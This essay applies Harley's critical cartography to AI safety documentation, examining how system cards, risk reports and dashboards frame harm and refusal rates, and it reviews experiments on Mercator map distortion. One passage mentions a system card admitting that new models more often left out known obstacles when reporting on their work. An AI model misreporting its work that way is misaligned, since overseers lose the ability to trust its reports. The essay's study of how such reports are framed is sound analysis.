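# Critical cartography and AI safety documents: do model cards and dashboards shape what overseers believe?

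## AI safety documents, their readers and what framing means

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a document with each one, describing what the model can do, how they tested it and what they did about the dangers they found. Overseers, meaning anyone outside the developing team who has to judge a model, include regulators, legislators, auditors, corporate buyers and ordinary citizens. They rarely have the means to test a large model themselves, so their beliefs about it depend a good deal on what the developer chose to write down.

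Critical cartography is a branch of geography that studies maps as instruments of persuasion and power as well as records of terrain. J. B. Harley, a historian of maps, argued that every map persuades because drawing one requires deciding what to include and what to leave out. Safety documents involve similar choices, since someone has to pick the tests, categories, order and units. It is harder to tell whether those choices change what overseers believe, and then what they do.

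### From model card to system card

The model card was the first of these documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released machine-learning model should come with a structured record of one to two pages. Mitchell, Wu and their colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, were concerned that models worked better for some groups than others and that nobody had recorded the differences. Companies had released face-analysis systems that made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and the errors came to light only after the systems were in use and the people they failed spoke up.

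The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The central section is the quantitative analyses, in which the developer breaks results down by group and by combinations of groups. This can show differences in error rates that a single accuracy figure would hide. In a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, the program was wrong much more often when it labelled an older man as smiling than when it labelled anyone else as smiling.

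Mitchell and colleagues also saw that an accurate figure can be more useful to one party than to another. In surveillance, for example, the people running a detection system may care most about how often it misses someone, while the people being watched may care more about how often it flags the wrong person. They recommended reporting both error rates and explaining which one the developer had prioritised. But they wrote that a card's usefulness "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", and they doubted that standardisation would soon prevent misleading results, deliberate or not. They left the study of how readers interpret the cards to future work.

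System cards grew out of the complaint that documenting a model alone is too narrow. A model does little on its own, and users meet it inside a product with filters, instructions and connections to other software. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, credits Meta with formalising the idea that risk belongs to the whole system. Meta's own cards explain in plain language things like how Instagram ranks posts. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, use the name for the much longer report that accompanies a major model and covers its capabilities, risks and safeguards. Companies still use different names for these documents. Google calls its own model cards, and Microsoft publishes similar documents called "Transparency Notes".

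Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an example of the current form, runs past 190 pages and opens with a three-page executive summary. It then covers tests for catastrophic risks (such as help with biological weapons), hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, behaviour when the model acts on its own as an agent, and whether its conduct matches its developer's intentions. The main text ends with a chapter on the model's possible welfare and a long one on capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside testers contributed some. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is available both as a PDF and as a small website with a change log, a safety overview and separate pages for each category of danger.

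A risk report is a developer's written argument about how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, but its risk reports come out on a separate schedule and cover all its models at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February is organized by threat. It starts with sabotage by the model itself and supports its conclusion about that threat with numbered claims. The two series depend on each other. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its executive summary attributed the change, in one sentence, to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests and referred readers to the August risk report.

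Safety dashboards are web pages or scorecards that summarise results or ratings for several models or companies. OpenAI opened one, its safety evaluations hub, in May 2025, with figures on false statements, harmful content and attempts to get round a model's rules. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* explained that a system card describes a model at launch, whereas OpenAI meant to keep the hub up to date. Outsiders also make dashboards, such as Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which turns the published documents of 28 models from nine developers into a set of trading cards, partly to expose gaps in the reporting. The card for GPT-6 Astra reduces a document of many thousands of words to a picture, a few test scores and a large "CAP 99".

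### Who reads them, and how much

Mitchell and colleagues hoped model cards would reach a wide range of readers, including engineers choosing a model, policymakers, and people seeking a remedy for harm a model had caused them. The last group has probably benefited least. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation methods and 21 empirical studies in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit. They found "mixed support" for the benefits advocates expect and concluded that no single format can serve every reader. They also considered 50-page technical reports too dense for non-specialists.

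There seem to be no public figures on how many people read a system card from end to end. Most people probably learn about it second-hand, and the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 offers two examples of how. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), puts its section on safety and alignment after those on performance and on science and engineering. Gangwar's (2026) news story, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, starts with a three-point summary that covers general improvement, speed and price, and who can get access. The story mentions the safeguards and some earlier trouble further down, but a reader who stops at the summary learns nothing about safety tests.

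Specialist digests go much deeper but are still selective. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes long commentaries on these cards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he tells readers that he concentrates on what is new. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which covers OpenAI's November card, he tried to skip material that would "look exactly the way you would expect". That is sensible for people who read every instalment, but a newcomer sees only part of a card that was already selective.

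Official reporting channels can lead readers back to a company's own documents. Through the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, companies describe their safety practices to the OECD, an intergovernmental body. OpenAI's entry refers readers to the GPT-4o system card for the details of its adversarial testing.

### Two kinds of framing

Equivalence framing means presenting one fact in logically equivalent ways, such as "98.8% safe" or "1.2% unsafe". A perfectly logical reader would respond to both in the same way. Emphasis framing means making some true facts prominent and others hard to find, so that two readers who skim the same document may learn different facts. A framing effect is the difference in belief or decision between readers who get the same information presented differently.

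An invented example shows how the two mix. Suppose that a new model answers 1.2% of the harmful requests people send it, where its predecessor answered 0.8%. Suppose also that people send ten million such requests a day. The developer could truthfully choose any of these wordings:

| Wording | What the reader learns | What the reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| "98.8% safe" | How often the new model avoids a harmful answer | That the old model did better |
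| "0.4 percentage points worse" | The direction and absolute size of the change | Whether harmful answers are rare or common |
| "50% more harmful answers" | The change relative to the old rate | Whether the rate is now three in a hundred or three in a million |
| "120,000 harmful answers a day instead of 80,000" | The scale of the problem in use | What share of harmful requests the model handles properly |

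Only "98.8% safe" and "1.2% unsafe" are strictly equivalent. The daily count adds a fact about traffic, and each of the other wordings leaves something out. They become equivalent once the reader has both rates and the number of requests. A developer who reports all of these figures but leads with one wording is framing the result, and giving only that wording also withholds information.

The wordings feel so far apart because they divide the same change by different numbers. If the old failure rate is *f* and it increases by *d*, harmful answers rise by *d*/*f*, here 0.4/0.8, or 50%. Safe answers fall by *d*/(1 − *f*), here 0.4/99.2, or about 0.4%. Both relative changes are correct, but the first is 124 times the second. This gap widens as failures become rarer, so the choice of wording matters most for models that are already fairly safe.

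Readers also can't tell from any of the four wordings whether the change is real. If the developer tried 1,000 requests on each model, the rates amount to 12 harmful answers against 8, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 requests on each, the counts would be 1,200 against 800, and chance would be a poor explanation.

Real figures are close to the invented ones. On Claude's consumer website, Anthropic put the "harmless response rate" of Claude Opus 5 at 98.54%, against 98.79% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The failure rates were therefore 1.46% and 1.21%, or about a fifth more failures for the newer model. Without the website's extra safety instructions, the harmless response rates were 96.34% and 97.46%, which means 44% more failures. Anthropic described that second result as "slightly below that of recent models", and in the executive summary wrote of "high harmless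 response rates". For the opposite mistake, refusing a harmless request, it reported the failure rate instead, which was 0.47% on the website. Both mistakes were thus reported in the form that looks more reassuring, with one figure near 100% and the other near zero. However, Anthropic printed the rates for both models side by side with margins of error, so readers can calculate the less flattering figures themselves. This is harder for someone who reads only the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, because the summary describes a further drop as "slightly lower" without giving a number.

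### Four claims that need different evidence

An AI safety document can be selective, the selection can favour someone, and the document can change readers' beliefs and their decisions. These are four separate claims, and each can be true while the next is false. Showing that a document left things out therefore does not show that it misled a regulator.

Because no document contains everything, calling one selective tells readers little unless the critic names what is missing. Researchers can identify omissions by comparing documents with a checklist or with one another. They cannot tell from a checklist whether the developer never ran a test or ran it and did not report it. To find out, they would need access to the developer's internal record, since Winecoff and Bogen point out that published documents do not always reflect the full details even when a company has recorded them internally.

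To show that the selection favours someone, a critic has to fix a rule in advance, for instance that every change in a failure rate counts, and then check whether bad news gets gentler wording more often than good news. Collecting flattering examples isn't enough, because a long document will always contain some. Sometimes the wording understates good news. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes tests with jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get round a model's refusals. On requests about non-violent crime, the share of answers without unsafe content rose from 98.5% for the older o3 model to 99.5% for GPT-5's reasoning version. Unsafe answers therefore fell by two-thirds, but reporting the share of safe answers hid this improvement, and OpenAI called the two models generally "on par". The same card reports GPT-5's gains on false statements as relative reductions, of 26% for one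 version and 65% for another, which makes the gains look largest. Developers also sometimes put bad news near the start. By Mowshowitz's account, the opening highlights of the GPT-6.2 card include the admission that the new models more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

Close reading of a document can't establish whether it changes what readers believe. The direct test is to randomly assign people to read one of two versions that carry the same information, then ask how dangerous they think the model is. In the invented case, one group would read "98.8% safe, down from 99.2%" and the other "1.2% unsafe, up from 0.8%". Both versions have to include the older model's rate, because if only one group learns about that model, any difference between the groups may reflect what they knew rather than the wording. The choice of readers also matters, since a wording that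 sways a member of the public may not affect an auditor who converts percentages out of habit.

To show that framing changes decisions, researchers need evidence about what overseers do, such as approving a model, buying it, ordering an inspection or voting for a bill. Framing can change an overseer's beliefs without changing these actions. An agency whose rules require action above 1% has to act on 1.2%, however reassuring its staff find the prose. The decision can also come first, as when a legislator who has already made up their mind picks the wording that helps defend the vote. The best evidence would be an experiment in which real officials make choices with consequences. Failing that, researchers can look for cases where reviewers with different documents judged the same model, though such reviewers usually also differ in expertise and access.

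## Harley's argument that every map persuades

Harley, a geographer at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, developed this argument in three essays. *Maps, Knowledge, and Power* (1988, reprinted in Henderson and Waterstone 2009) describes how rulers, armies and landowners used maps. *Silences and Secrecy* (1988) examines what early modern European maps leave out. *Deconstructing the Map* (1989) extends the argument to every map, including the plainest government survey.

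Harley was attacking the common view that a good map mirrors the ground and only a bad one reflects a point of view. He drew on two French thinkers. Michel Foucault, a historian of ideas, looked for the unwritten rules that decide what a society accepts as knowledge. Jacques Derrida, a philosopher, developed deconstruction, a way of reading in which the reader starts from a text's margins, metaphors and footnotes and looks for places where they undercut its main claim. Harley used both, though he admitted that they were incompatible in some respects.

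### Written and unwritten rules

Harley argued that European mapmakers have followed two sets of rules since the seventeenth century, and that their textbooks contain only the technical set, which covers how to survey, measure and draw. The technical rules rest on the assumptions that the things on the map exist whether or not anyone maps them, that mathematics can describe them, and that others can check the result. Mapmakers who accept these rules can believe in progress, since each survey should be more accurate than the last. They can also dismiss a map that breaks the rules as not really a map.

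In 1988 Soviet officials admitted that their country had falsified its published maps for decades, and Western mapmakers welcomed this as a victory for truth. Harley thought their reaction implied that Western maps were free of politics. But as he pointed out in *Maps, Knowledge, and Power*, the United States Geological Survey left nuclear waste dumps off its official topographic maps. This omission is a smaller deception than moving a town, but a reader who has only the map can't detect either one.

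The social rules come from the beliefs of the mapmaker's society about religion, rank, politics and ethnicity. Harley described two in detail. One is the "rule of ethnocentricity", by which societies put themselves in the middle of the world. Babylon is at the centre of Mesopotamian maps, Delphi of Greek ones, Mecca of Islamic ones and Jerusalem of many Christian ones. Harley allowed for exceptions, but he was more interested in the habit's survival after good measurement arrived. Renaissance mapmakers had coordinates, fixed scales and Euclid's geometry, and they still put Europe in the middle.

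Harley's best-known case is the projection that Gerardus Mercator designed for navigators, on which a course of constant compass bearing is a straight line. To achieve this, Mercator had to stretch the map in both directions by a factor of 1/cos(latitude). This doubles lengths and quadruples areas at 60 degrees north, about the latitude of Oslo, but changes nothing at the equator. Europe therefore looks larger beside Africa than it is. In *Maps, Knowledge, and Power*, Harley doubted that Mercator had foreseen the projection's political effect, but he thought it "must have contributed much to a European sense of superiority".

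Harley's other rule was "the more powerful, the more prominent". When the royal engineer Jacques Gomboust surveyed Paris in 1652, he drew churches and great mansions as recognisable buildings but marked private houses with identical dots. Harley explained that people in such a society took it for granted that a castle mattered more than a peasant's house, so a mapmaker could follow the rule without being told to and without feeling that he had made a choice.

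### Six steps and a plain style

Social rules enter a map through ordinary work. Harley listed six steps in making one and called them all inherently rhetorical. He gave the list in a single sentence, but cases from elsewhere in his essays show what each step involves:

| Step | What the mapmaker decides | A case from Harley |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which features belong on the map | Mercator wanted his 1595 atlas to record the seats of princes and nobles |
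| Omission | What to leave off | In seventeenth-century Ireland, surveyors working for English owners sometimes left out the cabins of the native Irish |
| Simplification | How much detail to smooth away | Away from the interstates, American road atlases reduce the landscape to bare essentials |
| Classification | Which things count as the same kind | A French code of 1721 had separate signs for seven ranks of noble territory and five church ranks |
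| Hierarchy | Which things look more important | Castles sometimes got larger signs than villages that covered more ground |
| Symbols | What each sign looks like | On Boazio's 1599 map of Ireland, an outsized picture of a bishop's town heads the key |

Harley called maps rhetorical without meaning that they were dishonest. A surveyor's instruments can fix the position of a house, but the mapmaker's purposes have to determine whether the house belongs on the map and how big its sign should be. Harley concluded that propaganda maps and scientific maps do not differ in kind: "All maps state an argument about the world". Writing an AI system card involves much the same decisions about what to include and how prominently to show it.

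Harley argued that modern survey sheets, which have given up decoration, claim authority through their accuracy and plainness instead. Older maps had claimed it with royal arms, portraits of monarchs and, on maps of Africa, allegorical figures bringing Christianity. The accurate outline of France that Cassini made for Louis XIV was as patriotic as any inaccurate one. Sixteenth-century Protestant Bibles included plain maps of the Holy Land, partly to support the literal truth of the text. In a note to *Deconstructing the Map*, Harley even counted reliability diagrams, which show how well each part of a sheet was surveyed, among the devices by which mapmakers claim authority.

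If ornament, the lack of ornament, and an open statement of error all persuade, then no map could count against this part of Harley's argument. That may not have bothered Harley, who wanted to erase the distinction between rhetoric and science. But people deciding whether to rely on a map still need to tell a candid one from a misleading one, and the claim that all maps are rhetorical doesn't help them do that.

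### External and internal power

Harley uses the term "external power" for what patrons and states do to maps and with them. Spain and Portugal tried to keep their charts secret in the sixteenth century. Frederick the Great left the settlements on Prussian maps out of date to mislead invaders. *Silenzi e segreti*, the Italian version of Harley's *Silences and Secrecy*, mentions a modern equivalent, in which images from civilian satellites were deliberately degraded while military satellites captured far finer detail.

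Mapmakers exercise internal power through their routine work, when they choose categories and rules for generalising. This power affects what everyone can know about a place rather than acting on particular people, and Harley thought mapmakers mostly used it without noticing. A map can therefore serve the powerful even if nobody orders mapmakers to favour them. For example, John Rocque's 1755 plan of London shows the gracious new squares of Bloomsbury, but makes the streets around St Giles look respectable when they were fast becoming slums. Harley called such omissions silences, and applied the word both to what censors deleted and to what nobody thought to draw.

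External power may leave documents that a historian can quote, such as a king's commission or an army's secrecy order. Internal power usually leaves only the finished map, so the historian has to infer the mapmaker's habits from what the map leaves out. Using the word "power" for both makes it easy to treat these inferences as if they were as certain as the documented cases.

### The North Carolina highway map

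For a modern case, Harley turned to a 1986 essay by Denis Wood and John Fels on the official highway map of North Carolina. Wood later recalled on the blog Making Maps that they had spent fifty pages on the map. The state's first highway map, issued in 1916, was already partly an advertisement, since it showed proposed highways between the major cities (UNC Libraries, *North Carolina Official State Highway Maps*).

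Harley retells Wood and Fels's analysis of a North Carolina road map, which starts with the back of the sheet. The photographs there show a scimitar-horned oryx in the state zoo, a Cherokee woman making beaded jewellery, a ski lift and a sand dune, but no cities. The back also has a ferry timetable, a welcome from the governor and a prayer for motorists. On the front, North Carolina's roads form a bright network of red, black, blue and green, and the neighbouring states are pale yellow. Beside the title are the state flag, the state bird on a branch of the state flower, and the state insect in mid-flight.

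Harley acknowledged that drivers can still use the map to get from one town to another, but he argued that the state, which distributed millions of copies, also uses it to promote itself. For that purpose, the map presents the state as a place of natural wonders and Christian piety, loyal to its emblems and made for cars. Harley then imagined a mapmaker objecting that highway maps are supposed to exaggerate roads. He replied that mapmakers always defend themselves by pointing to some other, properly scientific map, and that those maps have their own symbolism.

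That reply deals with only half of the objection. Drivers need thick red roads, so the thickness can be explained without ideology, and the front of the sheet is weak evidence that the map persuades. The governor's message and the prayer on the back are strong evidence, because drivers don't need them and they are hard to explain except as promotion. Akerman (2002) argued that promoters wanted road maps in particular because motorists had to find their own way over long distances, which made them dependent on maps to an almost unique degree. He also described the idea that all maps are rhetorical as "familiar, if still contested".

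Harley closed his account of the highway map with the sentence "The myth is believable." He did not mention any driver who believed it.

### From selection to belief

Even if Harley was right about the maps, they may not have changed what readers believed. A map can change beliefs only if readers notice its emphasis, lack better information, and trust it. People who lived near St Giles in 1755 knew about the slums whatever Rocque drew. A motorist who sees the governor's photograph on a map may well dismiss it as publicity.

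Harley raised the question of how maps affect their readers several times. He observed that the road atlas was among the best-selling paperbacks in the United States and invited his audience to "try to gauge how this may have affected ordinary Americans' perception" of their country. He then described how bland the atlas was and asked whether such images affected how people think, but he did not measure the effect himself. In *Maps, Knowledge, and Power* he called the effect of putting one's own society at the centre of a map "difficult to gauge" and warned against assuming that similar designs produced similar world views. When he suggested that military maps make killing easier to contemplate, he wrote "we may speculate".

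In the main text of *Deconstructing the Map*, Harley called it arguable that world maps had helped to promote the world views of their time. He conceded most clearly in note 38 that the link between mapping and *mentalité*, the shared outlook of a period, "still has to be thoroughly explored". He then cited the geographer Thomas Saarinen, who in 1987 had tried to measure this influence by studying the mental maps of people in different parts of the world. So Harley knew that researchers could study this influence by asking readers, and that Saarinen had begun to do so.

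Harley had strong evidence that maps can carry out decisions, and it was better than his evidence that they persuade. In North America, colonists drew boundary lines across the lands of Indian nations, and people without training in survey geometry found those lines impossible to challenge. In 1947, British officials partitioned India with lines on a map that determined the lives and deaths of millions. Such maps don't need to persuade anyone, because once a court or a treaty adopts a boundary, it binds even people who have never seen the map or who think it unjust. These cases therefore give no reason to think that a larger castle sign on a map makes anyone respect castles more.

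### Andrews, Monmonier and the missing effect

Harley's essays came out as a book, *The New Nature of Maps*, in 2001, ten years after his death, with a critical introduction by his friend J. H. Andrews, a map historian. The geographer Mark Monmonier (2001) summarised the main objections in a review of the book. Andrews thought Harley saw sinister silences in mere blank spaces, and asked whether it was fair to accuse a mapmaker with nothing to show of withholding something. He also complained that Harley's explanations relied mostly on historical context and little or not at all on the maps. The missing Irish cabins illustrate this problem, because someone who already knows how English landlords regarded their tenants can read contempt into the gap, but the map might look the same if the client had simply paid for a plan of property boundaries.

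Harley had anticipated part of Andrews's objection. His definition of cartographic censorship excludes omissions caused by error or incompetence, or required by a map's scale and function. Historians can also sometimes show that the mapmaker knew more than he drew. Monmonier accepted the case of Willem Blaeu's world map, where comparing the 1617 and 1618 versions reveals the suppression of knowledge about Tierra del Fuego. He also thought Harley was at his best on colonial New England, where mapmakers left out Native settlements. These cases are convincing because evidence other than the blank space on the map shows that there was knowledge to leave out. Andrews's objection still applies when the blank space is a critic's only evidence.

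A story from northern Canada complicates the choice between suppression and innocent ignorance. Barbara Belyea tells it in a forum, introduced by Seemann, on Matthew Edney's book *Cartography: The Ideal and Its History*. In 1892 the Geological Survey of Canada sent J. B. Tyrrell to look for a new route to Lake Athabasca, through country that was largely blank on official maps. One of his Chipewyan canoemen, Ithingo, remarked that a river they were passing led to the caribou grounds. Tyrrell asked him to draw the way, and Ithingo sketched a chain of rivers and lakes on two sheets of the Survey's letterhead. The sketch was Tyrrell's only guide for the first of two famous expeditions. The Survey had not hidden anything by leaving the area blank, but the people who made the official maps had not yet asked those who knew the way.

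Monmonier went further than Andrews. He wrote that neither Harley nor anyone else had offered convincing evidence that Europeans' sense of superiority existed, or that the inflated sizes on Mercator maps had "even a minor impact on war, conquest, or diplomatic intrigue". The first doubt is odd, because historians can document European feelings of superiority from plenty of sources besides maps. The second is serious, and Monmonier was a sympathetic critic who thought it obvious that most maps were not neutral. He and Harley agreed that maps were selective but disagreed about whether anyone had shown that the selection had any effect. He added that ten years earlier, "in the smog of postmodern theorizing", he might not have said so. Researchers have since tested the Mercator claim on map readers.

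Harley's defenders have mostly replied by changing what they expect of his method. In 2015 *Cartographica*, the journal that had published *Deconstructing the Map*, marked the essay's anniversary with a special issue, and Thatcher (2018) drew on several of its contributors in *Cartography and Power*. Sarah Elwood valued deconstruction because it lets critics move back and forth between a map and the circumstances that produced it. This in effect answers Andrews, because it treats context as half of the method instead of something brought in without acknowledgment. Edney remarked that Harley had become a touchstone whom people cite to show that they have heard of critical cartography. Martin Dodge and Chris Perkins wanted researchers to go "beyond the map" and study how people make and use maps. Such research would at least consider readers, though observing how people use a map does not measure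 its effect on their beliefs.

### Maps as things people do

Rob Kitchin and Martin Dodge argued in 2007 that a map is never a finished object. As Thatcher explains their position, people remake a map every time they use it, and its power lies in those uses and increasingly in the software behind them. The same map can guide a driver home, serve as evidence in a property dispute and hang framed on a wall. If Kitchin and Dodge are right, nobody can work out a map's effect by studying the map alone, because the effect also depends on what the user is trying to do.

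Keith Clarke, a cartographer who disagrees with much of this theory, gives an example in Seemann's forum that supports the point about use. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US military printed more than 100 million map sheets, partly because soldiers folded them into their pockets and the sheets fell apart in the heat. Many people now look at a map on a screen for only a split second before a turn. Harley's readings depend on a viewer who looks long enough to absorb a hierarchy of signs, but a soldier or a driver may look only for the next junction.

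Edney, who directs the History of Cartography project that Harley helped to found, takes the idea furthest. He thinks "cartography" is itself a misleading concept because it lumps together at least fourteen ways of mapping under one set of false assumptions. He finds close readings of single maps illuminating but frustrating, since they yield isolated points in time with nothing to connect them. He says he wants to explain, with empirical evidence, how people "consume maps with effect". He also recalls, a little uncertainly, that Harley once conceded that sometimes you just need a map to tell you how to get home, which Edney calls a cop-out. He thinks scholars should work out when a map is mainly a practical tool and when it serves a political purpose, rather than declare all maps political and then make an exception for convenience.

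Belyea disagrees with Edney's description of a discourse as a network of people who produce and consume maps. She replies that for Foucault, a discourse is the set of forces that organises what people say and do, so "the discourse regulates the people, not the reverse". The disagreement affects what would count as evidence. On Edney's view, a researcher can follow a map from its makers to its users and look for changes along the way. If Belyea is right, makers and users already share the same assumptions, and their agreement with a map may show only that they grew up with those assumptions. A study would then have to find readers who saw different maps but are otherwise similar.

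### Counter-mapping

In 1988 Harley wrote that maps are "preeminently a language of power, not of protest". He thought computers were making this worse by concentrating the means of mapmaking in fewer hands. Within a few years activists were using maps against governments. The geographer Nancy Peluso introduced the term counter-mapping in 1995, in a study of forest politics in Indonesia. Thatcher credits the maps she described to Indigenous activists, whereas Huntley and Aizman, in *Mapping Up*, credit them to NGOs and foreign social scientists. In both accounts the mapmakers adopted the state's techniques to support customary claims to forest that official maps ignored.

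Counter-mappers depend on the authority that Harley wanted to expose. A customary claim gains standing from a measured map because officials respect measured maps. But Thatcher notes that a community that maps its ancestral land to secure it may also show others what they could loot there.

Tenants' groups in the United States have used the same approach against landlords. A landlord can hold each building through a separate company, which limits a tenant who sues to the assets of one company and hides how much the landlord controls. Activists in California, New York and Massachusetts built online tools that match property records to reveal common ownership. The magazine *High Country News* did something similar for American universities. Its project *Land-Grab Universities* draws lines from parcels of land taken from Indigenous nations to the universities that profited from them. The government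 gave the universities this land to sell under an act of 1862.

Huntley and Aizman use these projects to argue that critical cartographers in general have confused the kind of knowledge a map offers with the power the mapmaker has over the people mapped. Because maps show the ground from above, critics have tended to assume that the mapmaker also ranks above those people socially. This isn't true of a tenant who maps a landlord, which Huntley and Aizman call "mapping up."

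Harley's six steps still apply despite the charge, since a tenants' map also selects, classifies and ranks. But the charge does undermine the inference that the result will favour the powerful. The makers of these maps show the largest landlords prominently because they want to hold them to account. Whether a selection favours anyone, and whom, therefore has to be checked case by case.

Counter-mappers, though, offer little more evidence of their maps' effects than Harley did. Huntley and Aizman concede that the tenants' tools account for only a small part of what the housing movements behind them achieve, and they do not estimate how many evictions the tools prevented. They report that signs about the sale of Indigenous land now hang in department halls at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Huntley works, and that a student asked for Huntley's office label to be replaced with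 one naming the tribes whose 30,000 acres the sale had involved. This effect is small, but identifiable people learned something from a map and acted on it.

The philosopher of science Rasmus Grønfeldt Winther has since extended the comparison beyond geography. In *When Maps Become the World* (2020), he treats scientific theories and models as map-like because scientists also abstract from the world for particular purposes. He worries most that people will forget they are using an abstraction and take it for the thing itself, a mistake he calls pernicious reification. This can happen even when the representation is honest, and preventing it depends as much on the user as on the maker.

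## Experiments on whether maps change beliefs

The best-known claim about a map's effect on its readers is that the Mercator projection makes people overestimate the size of northern lands. Researchers can test this fairly easily, because the projection distorts areas by known amounts. Greenland looks about as large as Africa on a Mercator map, though Africa is about 14 times larger. People who have absorbed that picture should overestimate a country's size more the further it lies from the equator. Monmonier's complaint that nobody had shown any effect was mainly about war and diplomacy, but the map would presumably have to change beliefs about size before it could affect either.

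### Remembered sizes

Saarinen, a geographer Harley cited in a note, asked people in many countries to draw the world from memory. The Los Angeles Times' *Students’ Geographic Ignorance Revealed During Drawing Test* reported in 1987 that participants generally drew Africa too small and left much of it blank, which the article attributed to a lack of awareness of the Third World. Saarinen had expected people to know their own neighbourhood best, but found that language and political ties often mattered more. New Zealanders, for example, drew Britain in detail.

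*Relative Size of Continents on World Sketch Maps* (Billberg, Parton and Saarinen, 1996) used 438 of these sketches, from 22 places, to test whether people exaggerate the size of their home continent. *The Eurocentric Nature of Mental Maps of the World* (Saarinen, 1999) concluded from the wider project that people tend to put Europe in the middle of the map, draw it much too large and know it in more detail than any other continent.

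These sketches fit Harley's rule of ethnocentricity quite well, at least for Europeans, but they are poor evidence that the Mercator projection distorts people's beliefs. People could have learned to overestimate Europe's size from school history or the news. They may also draw a continent larger when they know many of its countries, because they need room to fit them in. To attribute the distortion to the projection, a researcher has to show that people exaggerate the size of Greenland and Alaska too.

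In 2006, Sarah Battersby and Daniel Montello gave students in Santa Barbara a more exact task. Each student saw the outline of a country and moved a slider until its size looked correct beside the contiguous United States. In results published in 2009, they found no sign that the estimates followed either the Mercator map or the Robinson projection, which distorts areas less and was the National Geographic Society's standard from 1988 to 1998.

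Those students had grown up with printed atlases. Google Maps appeared in 2005 with a version of Mercator and showed the whole world that way until 2018, so a younger generation might have come out differently. Lapon, De Maeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Young People’s Area Estimation of Countries and Continents*, therefore repeated the task in 2017 with 34 American students and 27 Belgian ones, who used Europe as their yardstick. Here are some of the Americans' average estimates, on a scale where the United States without Alaska and Hawaii counts as 1,000:

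| Region | Rough latitude | True area | Average estimate | Estimate divided by true area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 72° N | 277 | 957 | 3.5 |
| Alaska | 64° N | 220 | 319 | 1.5 |
| Mexico | 23° N | 252 | 451 | 1.8 |
| Guatemala | 15° N | 14 | 394 | 28 |
| Ethiopia | 9° N | 141 | 485 | 3.4 |
| Venezuela | 7° N | 117 | 409 | 3.5 |

Anyone who looked only at Greenland would think the Mercator effect was real, since the students made it three and a half times too big. But they did much the same to Ethiopia and Venezuela, which lie near the equator. They inflated Alaska less than Mexico, although American students presumably know more about Alaska than about most places that far north. Guatemala shows the strongest pattern in the data, which is that people overestimate small places. Lapon and colleagues described this pattern with the equation

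estimated area = *k* × (true area)^β

and put β at 0.63 for the Americans and 0.79 for the Belgians. With β at 0.63, a country ten times as large as another gets an estimate only about 4.3 times as large. Psychologists find the same compression when people judge the sizes of ordinary objects, so it needs no map to explain it.

The student studies are weaker evidence against a Mercator effect than they look. Across the regions tested, true area and Mercator area correlated at about 0.95, so estimates that matched one would match the other nearly as well. In the 2006 data, the students' estimates correlated at 0.74 with true area and 0.71 with Mercator area, which hardly separates the two. The correlation between a region's latitude and how much students overestimated its area was 0.39 in 2006, 0.35 for the Americans in 2017 and 0.18 for the Belgians. None of these was statistically significant,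 but with only 25 to 29 regions, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant. Both American results came close, in the direction expected from a Mercator effect.

### The worldwide test

A much larger study, *The Influence of Map Projections on People's Global-Scale Cognitive Map* (Lapon, Ooms and De Maeyer, 2020), settled the matter for most purposes. It used a five-minute online game, available in eight languages and shared through social media. Each player saw ten pairs of countries, regions or continents and resized them until the proportions looked right. More than 130,000 people took part in three months. Removing incomplete entries and apparent guessing left 97,082 people and 970,820 estimates.

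The researchers also ran a better test of the projection, using seven pairs in which one country lay near the equator and the other at least 35 degrees of latitude away, because Mercator distorts these pairs most. Canada is about three times the size of India, for instance, but looks more than 14 times the size on a Mercator map. For these seven pairs, people's estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true proportions, 0.76 with those on a Robinson map and 0.64 with those on a Mercator map.

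Someone might still suspect a weak Mercator influence underneath the generally good estimates. The published figures allow a rough check, since the true and Mercator proportions of the seven pairs had a correlation of 0.893. The partial correlation, meaning what is left of the link between estimates and Mercator size after allowing for true size, is

(0.636 − 0.807 × 0.893) / √((1 − 0.807²)(1 − 0.893²)) ≈ −0.32.

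If the Mercator projection had influenced people, this number would be positive. It is negative, and although seven pairs are too few to interpret that, the predicted effect does not appear. Older people, who had seen more Mercator maps at school, did not follow the projection more closely than younger ones.

The results for continents were odder. People overestimated Europe's size relative to every other continent, as Saarinen's sketches would suggest. But they did not overestimate North America, which the Mercator projection also enlarges, and they overestimated Africa relative to every continent except Europe. Lapon and colleagues wondered whether people hear "Europe" named as a unit in the news more often than other continents, but left the question open.

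One result suggests that maps have some influence. Among educated young men, those from countries where most players picked the Robinson map as the most familiar made better estimates than those from countries where most picked Mercator. The researchers took this as a reason to use less distorted maps. But countries that teach with Robinson maps may also teach more geography in general, which could explain the difference. Jamaica is also an exception, since its players estimated badly even though half of them chose Robinson.

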